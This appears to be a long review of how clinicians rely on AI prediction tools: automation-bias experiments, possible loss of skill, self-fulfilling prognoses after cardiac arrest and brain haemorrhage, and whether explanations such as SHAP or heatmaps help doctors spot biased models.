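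A shared mistake can also go unnoticed for a long time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could hardly have discovered this themselves, because they see alerts one patient at a time. The researchers did not measure how often the lack of an alert had reassured anyone.

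Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that selects people for extra medical help and found that it used past healthcare spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of patients identified for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Two doctors comparing notes would not have discovered the problem, since both would have seen the same score.

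### Physicians who could see the outcomes

Clinicians might learn that a tool was wrong if they could see how every patient fared. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

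The labels were false, because both groups responded identically. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference in recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

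| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

False labels would have kept some real patients from recovering. In the first experiment, the average physician left untreated about 13 of the 30 patients labeled "lowly sensitive", and six or seven of those 13 would have recovered only with the drug.

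The physicians' choices also made the labels look somewhat more accurate than they were. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician had to compare just the treated patients in each group to see that the drug worked equally well in both.

Physicians in the second experiment had no such excuse. The average physician left 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway, the same rate as among the treated. Yet physicians rated the useless drug at nearly 50 for this group. Part of that error has little to do with AI, because people tend to credit a treatment when recovery is common, and the researchers chose a high recovery rate to encourage this illusion. The 20-point gap between the two groups shows the labels'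 influence more clearly.

Following the labels may have been reasonable at first, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other facts about the patients and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors also learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. But they argue that the physicians rated the drug after seeing 60 outcomes, so those ratings at least should have reflected the evidence.

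It is also unclear how much the AI mattered, and labels from any source might have had a similar effect. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw no labels, or one that thought a human expert had assigned them. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes, although the researchers had not explicitly told them that the classification came from an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, there was no detectable link between how they treated patients and their attitude to AI, or how reliable they thought the system was.

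The labels predicted who would benefit from treatment, which makes these experiments closer to prognosis than most research on automation bias. Participants could learn from outcomes more easily than an oncologist who relies on a five-year prediction and must wait five years to find out what happened. But an oncologist also knows the disease and can examine the patient, which makes learning easier.

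### False advice about mammograms and written cases

In the best-known earlier experiment, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings on breast images. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

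Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These gaps probably overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. Systems in clinical use are also wrong much less often than the 12 times in 40 in this experiment. Sánchez describes another experiment, in which physicians received identical wrong advice from what they thought was either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases, which again suggests that the problem lies in how people take advice, whether from a machine or a person.

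Later experiments used text instead of images. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult the language model GPT-4o. One group got the model's normal suggestions, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the group with the planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

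Training did not fully protect these physicians, even though nobody required them to use the model. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Sánchez suggests that one reason advice in fluent prose might be hard to resist is that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, whereas a radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

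Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw in a pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). The 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 written cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, which were deliberately wrong in 11 cases. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). They trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway.

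The 50% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of automation bias. The researchers did not record what participants would have decided alone, so participants might have made some of the same errors without the tool. The experiment was also not designed to test independent diagnosis, and most participants were nurses. Participants were not following the tool blindly, since they made the right call in 66% of cases and would have done so in only 48% by accepting every recommendation. They learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct, which may have helped them, although it also let them see that this tool was wrong about half the time.

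### Dermatologists who kept to their own answers

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found much less over-reliance. This study also had 223 participants, but they were dermatologists, mostly recruited through their professional association in Germany. Each rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and it was wrong for five of the 24 lesions.

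The dermatologists had the right answer and then received wrong advice from the AI in 569 cases. They kept their answer in 487 of these and abandoned it in 82 (14%). They also rarely followed correct advice, correcting themselves in only 139 (10%) of the 1,384 cases in which they began with the wrong answer and the AI was right.

The participants' overall accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%. If they had followed the AI every time, it would have been 79%. Over-reliance produced 82 errors in this study, while ignoring correct advice left 1,245 errors in place, so a hospital that worried only about automation bias would have missed the larger problem.

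The 14% and 10% are not quite comparable because the researchers counted ratings in the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist who became slightly less sure could therefore go from correct to wrong, but going from wrong to correct often required crossing the whole middle band.

Several features of the experiment may have encouraged the dermatologists to keep their answers. They were judging a familiar kind of image, whereas the physicians in the Vinas experiments faced an invented disease. They knew the AI would be wrong about one time in five. They also answered before seeing the advice, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. Answering first cannot be the whole explanation, because the GPs who judged possible bowel cancer also did so and still moved, on average, just over halfway towards the algorithm.

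### Experience, time pressure and hard cases

Experience usually makes clinicians less susceptible to false advice. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many cases right as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear infections, reports automation bias as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that the AI misled clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis. The ratio was 1.4 for medical students, 1.2 for physicians with up to five years' experience, 1.1 for those with six to ten years and 0.9 for those with at least 11.

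Pathologists show a similar pattern. When the model in the larynx study classified a cancer as something much less serious, two of the less experienced pathologists followed it. When it made a similar error, one specialist rejected its suggestion of a mild abnormality and diagnosed a severe one, which was still wrong but less dangerous for the patient. The model had marked all six of its missed cancers as low-confidence predictions, but Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues found that the less experienced pathologists did not take this into account. In interviews for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, one cancer professional said that younger colleagues were more easily influenced by an AI's results.

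Experience gives clinicians only limited protection against following a wrong prediction. The physicians in the Vinas experiments had practised for 11 to 13 years on average. More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. In the ear study, by contrast, the most experienced physicians were also the least likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. Years of experience made almost no difference to how much weight palliative clinicians gave to advice about a prognosis, in the one experiment that measured this. Experience may help more when a clinician can check the answer by looking, as with an eardrum or a slide, than when the outcome has not happened yet.

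In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, they did half of the images under a time limit. The AI improved their performance overall, but they sometimes abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The rate of this automation bias was about 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in earlier studies in other specialties.

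These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but they left the final estimates further from the truth, because hurried experts moved closer to the AI's figure. Some of this reliance is sensible, since time limits made the experts less accurate when they worked alone and the AI offset part of that loss. As with the oncology panels, the 7% may also include some ordinary inconsistency, because no group repeated the task without the AI.

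The 2026 pilot cannot show how time pressure affects reliance on predictions, because the series with a 45-second limit and the series without one used different cases. Rosbach and colleagues cite research outside medicine in which some studies found that people rely on automation more under time pressure and others found that they rely on it less.

In the pilot, participants trusted a recommendation about half a point less on the seven-point scale when they thought the case would be hard to diagnose, perhaps because they doubted that any person or tool could be sure. But lower trust offers little protection against a wrong recommendation if the clinician has no better answer.

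Difficulty matters more when a tool's errors fall on cases that clinicians also find hard. The slides of the six cancers that the pathology model missed included some with crushed tissue, some cut at awkward angles and one with a tumour beneath a normal surface. Pathologists found some of the same slides hard to read. Küper's team, by contrast, chose at random which lesions the AI would get wrong. Clinicians can spot a wrong answer on an easy case, so experiments that assign errors at random may underestimate how often clinicians would follow a real tool's mistakes.

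### Whether clinicians lose skill

A clinician who relies on a tool may become worse at working without it. Sánchez searched four databases and found only one study with direct evidence of this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

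In the 1,443 colonoscopies studied, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

The main objection is that this was a before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness as the second Utrecht study. Three months on either side is too short to rule out a seasonal pattern or an existing trend, or to show whether any loss lasts. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and points out that a change in behaviour or organisation might have caused it, rather than a loss of ability.

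Even if the drop is real, patients as a whole may still benefit from the AI. In a randomised trial of 685 patients elsewhere, similar software raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. That gain is larger than the Polish drop, but the two studies' starting rates were too different for subtracting one from the other to make much sense. The loss would affect patients whose doctor had grown used to the AI but had to work without it.

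It is uncertain how far this applies to prognosis. Finding an adenoma requires constant attention to a moving image, and a doctor who expects a prompt may watch less closely. Estimating a patient's chance of surviving a year depends on knowledge and judgement, which may fade more slowly. Doctors may also have less skill to lose, because their forecasts are already uneven. Seeing many accurate predictions might even help them learn which risks are realistic.

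On the other hand, people get better at forecasting by committing to an estimate and finding out what happened. A junior doctor who always sees the tool's figure first has fewer chances to do so. She may then have no estimate of her own to compare with the tool's, and so no reason to question a prediction that is badly wrong. Her dependence would also make the tool seem more valuable. According to EMARKETER, the JAMA article predicts that AI will pull further ahead of physicians, partly because physicians will lose skills, but a gap that grew for that reason would not mean the tool had improved. To test whether clinicians lose skill at prognosis this way, researchers would need to measure their unaided forecasts before and after months of using a tool, and compare them with the forecasts of colleagues who never had one.

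## When treatment decisions make a prognosis come true

Learning a patient's outcome can mislead clinicians when the forecast has changed the treatment. A doctor who expects a patient to die may treat less aggressively. The patient may then die for lack of treatment, and the death will seem to confirm the forecast.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes an imaginary 62-year-old patient, Hans, whose heart stops. Doctors restart it, but he remains in a coma, and tests over the next few days suggest severe brain damage. His doctors and family decide to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will know, because his death looks the same whether or not he could have recovered.

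A prediction is self-fulfilling if it helps to cause the outcome it forecasts, and self-defeating if it helps to prevent it.

### A hundred patients without hope

Suppose a tool labels 100 patients hopeless, although 30 of them would survive with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, they all die, and every prediction looks correct in the hospital's records, including the 30 that were wrong.

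Now suppose that doctors go on treating some of these patients, picking them at random.

| Patients who keep full treatment | Expected survivors | Apparent error rate, all 100 patients | Apparent error rate, treated patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | Unknown |
| 20 | 6 | 6% | 30% |
| 50 | 15 | 15% | 30% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

Counting all 100 patients understates the error unless everyone gets treatment. Counting only the treated patients gives the right figure, and a few of them are enough to raise suspicion. If ten patients keep full treatment and each has a 30% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Rarer errors take more treated patients to detect. If only 5% of the patients could survive, doctors would have to treat 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing a survivor.

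When doctors disagree about whether to treat patients with a poor prognosis, some of those patients are treated, and their outcomes provide evidence about whether the prognosis was right. A hospital that withdrew treatment from all such patients would get a perfect score for agreement in a study of consistency, but its doctors could not discover from those patients' outcomes that the prognosis was wrong.

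Natural variation in doctors' treatment decisions is less informative than random assignment. Doctors tend to continue treating the patients who seem strongest, so the survival of those patients may overstate everyone else's chances. This variation can still test a prognosis, and sometimes the prognosis holds up. In the German cohort described in *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, doctors continued life support for some comatose patients despite poor test results. The researchers followed these patients over the long term and found no unexpected late recoveries.

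### A harmful model that looks accurate

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients and still rank them well by risk. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that uses tumour growth to predict whether a patient will live another six months, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

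To see what happens to the AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
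| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 additional deaths within six months. The AUC rises because the policy has widened the survival gap that the model uses to rank patients.

The proof covers a deliberately simple case with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one feature that divides patients into two groups. Before doctors have the model, they treat either everyone or no one. Once they have it, they treat only one of the groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors treat only the patients with the better outlook, and the treatment does not lower anyone's chance of survival, the AUC cannot fall, however well or badly the model ranked patients beforehand.

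Whether patients gain or lose depends on what doctors did before deployment. If the hospital had never offered radiotherapy and then began giving it to one group that benefited from it, the AUC would also rise, but patients would be better off. A high AUC after deployment can therefore occur whether patients were helped or harmed.

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Harm also occurred without the strong difference in treatment effect between groups that the radiotherapy example had. In practice, however, doctors rarely treat everyone alike before a model is introduced, and models use many features. The result proves that a model can discriminate well while its use harms patients, but not how often this happens.

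Doctors use some prognostic scores to decide whom to treat less. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment. Treating these patients less may be right if treatment does little for them, but accurate forecasts of their deaths cannot show that it does little.

### A good tool that seems to get worse

Treatment can also make a prognosis wrong, when doctors give an effective treatment to the patients at highest risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmission. A high predicted risk may prompt extra care that keeps the patient at home, and the prediction then counts as a mistake.

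Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. Without treatment, 50 of the 200 will have one, and a model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. If doctors give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk, the number of heart attacks falls to 30 and the AUC falls to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it, and the number of heart attacks would return to 50.

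Calibration deteriorates too, because the model still predicts 40% for patients who now have a 20% risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay perfectly calibrated after changing treatment only if the change didn't affect the outcome. They conclude that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. That goes slightly too far, because they consider only one outcome. If a model led clinicians to stop giving some patients an ineffective treatment, survival and calibration would stay the same, but those patients would avoid its side effects.

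Retraining the model on recent patients can undo the benefit. The retrained model would predict a 20% risk for the high-risk patients. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, they will stop giving this group the drug, and its risk will return to 40%. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that naive updating can make models perform worse in this kind of setting.

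A hospital could misuse this argument to excuse a bad tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it offers another way to interpret results such as those of the Epic Sepsis Model. If doctors acted on the model's alerts early enough to prevent sepsis, some of the alerts counted as false were successes. But this cannot explain the sepsis episodes the model missed, because doctors had no alert to act on.

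### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

The best clinical evidence on self-fulfilling prognosis comes from patients who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Most of those who die do so after a decision to withdraw life support. *The Prognosis After Cardiac Arrest* (Zumbrunn, Blatter and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors usually base their prognosis for these patients on examinations, scans and laboratory tests, because risk models are not yet widely used.

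The same problem affects prognostic scores. *Predicting in-hospital cardiac arrest outcomes* examined CASPRI, a score for patients whose hearts stop in hospital, and found that doctors were more likely to withdraw life support early from patients with worse scores. Some of the score's apparent accuracy may therefore come from these withdrawals, whether or not the doctors had seen the score.

Withdrawing care in the first three days is the most worrying, because the tests are least reliable then. A registry study summarised in NEJM, the American medical journal, compared 459 patients whose doctors withdrew care within three days with 1,162 similar patients whose doctors did not. Of the patients without early withdrawal, 43% survived with good brain function. An earlier study estimated that 16% of patients would have survived neurologically intact if doctors had waited. Either figure may be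 too high, because matching patients on recorded facts cannot account for everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths at one American centre. Most of the patients had died after clinicians withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the rest after organ failure or another arrest. For each patient, three or four experts estimated the chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

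In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, but all of them did so in only 16%. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 14% of cases, and all of them did so in just 18 of the 1,431. So in most cases where recovery seemed possible, the estimated chance was low and the experts disagreed. Their estimates can't be checked against actual outcomes. They may be too pessimistic, because the experts knew that the patients had died and had trained in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken prognoses.

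### Evidence from places where withdrawal is rare

Doctors in South Korea and parts of Italy seldom withdraw life support, so researchers can use their patients to estimate what might have happened elsewhere if treatment had continued. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn life support more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest. They matched as many of these patients as they could with similar Korean and Italian patients who had continued treatment.

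It also counted how many warning signs from European guidelines each patient had. These signs include absent pupil and corneal reflexes, a severely abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and high blood levels of NSE, a protein that damaged nerve cells release.

| Outcome at six months | Life support withdrawn | Korean matches | Italian matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs: good recovery | 0% | 0% | 0% |
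| Two or more signs: alive with severe disability | 0% | 15% | 25% |
| All matched patients: good recovery | At most one patient | 18% | 26% |
| All matched patients: alive with severe disability | 1% | 14% | 22% |

Withdrawing life support from patients with at least two signs apparently prevented no good recoveries, though it did prevent survival with severe disability. All the good recoveries among the Korean and Italian patients occurred in people with fewer than two signs, so the recovery rate in that group must be higher than the 18% and 26% in the table. The abstract gives those percentages for patients with an uncertain prognosis, but the results section gives them for all matched patients. Only 303 of the 497 patients who had life support withdrawn had two or more signs on record.

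Differences between the countries, rather than the withdrawals, may explain some of this gap. The team found Korean matches for 60% of the patients and Italian matches for 33%, and the causes of cardiac arrest differed between the original studies. When Lagebrant and colleagues matched patients from the whole of each study, including those who had woken up, the rate of good recovery was 31–32% whether or not doctors practised withdrawal. But fewer than a fifth of the trial patients had treatment withdrawn after 72 hours. Even if a fifth or a quarter of those patients could have recovered, withdrawal would lower the overall rate by only three to five percentage points, and small differences in care could conceal a drop of that size.

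Two further studies support the rule of requiring at least two signs. In *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, Youn, Park and colleagues (2022) applied the rule to 660 Korean patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day. It correctly predicted a poor outcome for about 60% of the patients who did badly, and did not wrongly predict one for any of the 108 who recovered well. Because only 108 patients recovered well, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.4%. Single tests were less safe. CT scans wrongly suggested severe damage in 9 of the 99 scanned patients who recovered.

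Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, studied 101 German patients who were comatose after three days and whose doctors continued life support for at least four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well. One of them had shown two warning signs in the first week, but both had disappeared by the second. By day 14, nobody with two or more signs went on to recover, although only 16 patients had that many. The study excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment early, so it cannot show directly what would have happened to them, but their test results were similar to or worse than those of patients who did badly despite continued care.

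### Do-not-resuscitate orders after brain haemorrhage

After a bleed in the brain, a pessimistic forecast often leads to a do-not-resuscitate order. The order should mean only that staff will not attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. But in practice an early order leads to less aggressive care in general, according to *Mechanical Ventilation for Comatose Patients with Inoperative Acute Intracerebral Hemorrhage*. *Early do-not-resuscitate orders in intracerebral haemorrhage* (Brizzi, Abul-Kasim and colleagues, 2012) cites North American studies that linked early orders with higher mortality.

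Sicker patients are more likely to receive do-not-resuscitate orders, so a link with mortality does not prove that the orders caused deaths. More suggestive evidence comes from a British centre where survival improved markedly after it introduced a package of prompt treatments. In *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) attribute the improvement to a fall in orders during the first 24 hours. However, the package changed several parts of care at once, and doctors may have written fewer orders because more patients were doing well.

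### What guidelines advise about early prognosis

Under international guidelines, doctors should wait at least 72 hours after a cardiac arrest before making a neurological prognosis, and should combine several kinds of test. Under the European rules that Youn and colleagues examined, a poor outcome counts as "likely" only if the patient is still deeply unconscious, has at least two warning signs, and has no sedative distorting the examination. For patients whom doctors have cooled, the American Heart Association's 2020 revision counts the 72 hours from the return to normal temperature rather than from the arrest.

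*The neurological phoenix* reports that the 2025 guidelines also advise against predicting a poor outcome solely because the EEG does not react to stimulation. Separate guidance on prolonged disorders of consciousness, which Goetze and colleagues cite, advises doctors not to assume during the first 28 days that the outlook is always poor.

Doctors do not always follow this advice. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports German hospital data in which doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients whose prognosis was still uncertain. Some trials now enforce stricter rules. Under the protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an outside physician assesses the prognosis without knowing which trial treatment the patient received, and makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support.

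### Judging a tool by its effect on patients

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial like the one in Utrecht, in which only a random selection of clinicians see the model's predictions. Such trials require many clinicians and patients, and they can miss a harm common to both groups. If all doctors already withdraw treatment from patients whom a tool classifies as hopeless, those patients will die in both groups and the trial will show no difference.

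When a trial is impractical, hospitals can track treatments and outcomes as well as the tool's accuracy. If one group starts receiving less treatment and more of its patients then die, the hospital should investigate, even if the AUC has risen. These before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than a trial, but they are a better guide than accuracy alone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focused on predictive performance.

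Another remedy is to build models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment, such as the chance of recovery if life support continues for two more weeks. A doctor could then distinguish patients who will die even with treatment from those who will die only without it. Researchers would need data on similar patients who received the treatment. If every patient with a certain test result has had life support withdrawn, researchers need data or assumptions from elsewhere to estimate what treatment would have achieved. Korean and Italian records can provide some of the missing data, though Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors there may still treat patients less intensively when they expect them to do badly.

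Delaying the prognosis reduces errors more directly. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first test result within 14 days instead of the last, false alarms rose from 3% to 18% for absent reflexes and from 0% to 10% for the EEG. But waiting takes up intensive care beds and may mean more patients survive with severe disability. It also leaves many cases unresolved, because fewer than a quarter of the German patients who did badly had two or more warning signs by day 14. If every doctor withdraws treatment as soon as the wait is over, the remaining errors will be as hard to detect as before.

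## Explanations, warnings and the rules that require them

Waiting a few days can make a prognosis after cardiac arrest more accurate, but many clinicians must act on the prediction they already have. Regulators and designers have mostly tried to help them by disclosing more about the tool. They hope that a doctor who can see why a tool gave its answer will notice when the answer is wrong. Experiments so far provide little evidence that this works, although most of them concern diagnosis and test only a narrow kind of explanation.

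### What there is to explain

Developers can describe the whole model, including whose records they built it from, which facts it uses and how often it is right. They can also explain a single prediction by listing the facts that raised or lowered the patient's predicted risk. Or they can state how uncertain the prediction is, for example by giving a risk of 30% with a plausible range of 20% to 42%. The range shows the uncertainty in the 30% estimate itself, which is separate from the uncertainty about what will happen to the patient. A tool built on thousands of similar patients and one built on a dozen may give the same estimate, but the second should give a much wider range.

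These disclosures reveal different problems. A hospital might learn from a description of the model that the data included nobody over 85. A doctor might see from the reasons for one prediction that a mistyped blood result had produced an alarming risk estimate. But a doctor who sees only those reasons cannot tell whether anyone has tested the tool on patients like hers.

Some tools need no separate explanation. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguishes models that people can follow directly, such as decision trees and regressions, from "black box" models that need a second method to explain them afterwards. Anyone can redo a bedside score on paper and see which facts added points, which is not possible with a large neural network.

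### How a prediction is divided among a patient's features

SHAP, a widely used method of explaining black-box models, divides a prediction among the facts used to make it. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death within a year for a patient who is 84 and has been in hospital twice this year. SHAP compares the model's predictions with and without each fact, substituting values from other patients for the facts it leaves out.

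| Facts the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Age only | 16% |
| Admissions only | 20% |
| Both | 34% |

Age adds 6 percentage points if it comes first (10% to 16%) but 14 if it comes after the admissions (20% to 34%). SHAP averages the two, which gives age 10 points. The admissions add 10 or 18 points, for an average of 14. The doctor's screen would show a starting risk of 10%, plus 10 points for age and 14 for admissions, making 34%. With more facts, the method averages over every possible order, or over a sample of them.

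These figures show how the model calculated its prediction, not what caused the patient's illness. Whatever put her in hospital made her more likely to die, not the two admissions themselves. If her doctor kept her at home during the next crisis, the model would predict a lower risk than if he had admitted her, even though her real risk might be higher.

An explanation can also accurately describe a faulty model. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model built on those records may assign women a lower risk. The explanation would then correctly list "female" among the reasons for a low prediction, but this would be a bad reason to reassure the patient.

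Another method, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the black box for cases similar to the patient's. Hildt warns that the simple model may not work the way the black box does. She describes a study of three neural networks that graded Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Each was more than 82% accurate, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. The scans were the same, so the differences must have come from the networks or from LIME.

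### A biased model with its bias on display

The best-known test of whether explanations expose errors is a randomised vignette study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at Michigan published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. The task was diagnosis, so the study is indirect evidence about prognosis.

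Each clinician saw nine cases. Six came with an AI prediction, one with advice from a hypothetical colleague, and two with neither. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the team had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The team randomly selected 226 of the clinicians to also see an explanation, a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model. For the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs.

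Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reports how far each version moved them from that baseline.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions cut clinicians' accuracy to about 62%, and adding heatmaps raised it only to about 64%. This gain was 2.2 points, compared with 1.5 points when the model was sound. If heatmaps helped clinicians recognise bad predictions, the gain should have been much larger with the biased model. When clinicians saw no explanations, most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, and explanations did little to prevent this.

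Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice the flaws, because the model relied only on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. But a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, not how they influenced it. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the spine may think the model has detected something she can't see. A prognostic tool would more often list its reasons in words, and a doctor might find a reason such as "pneumonia likely because the patient is 80" easier to question. The study did not test that format. It was also an online survey, and its participants were younger than the average clinician.

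### Explanations in other experiments

Many studies of explanations cannot show whether they help clinicians reject wrong advice, because the tool being tested never gives any. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, as its authors acknowledge. In that design, anything that persuades people to agree with the tool will improve their accuracy.

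*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from seeing the scans a third time, because the surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence.

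Another of the eight studies found that people preferred counterfactual explanations to two other kinds. A counterfactual shows how an image would have to change for the model to change its answer. The 118 participants, who were not medical experts, reported better understanding, more satisfaction and more trust with counterfactuals. More trust helps when a prediction is right but makes a wrong prediction more dangerous.

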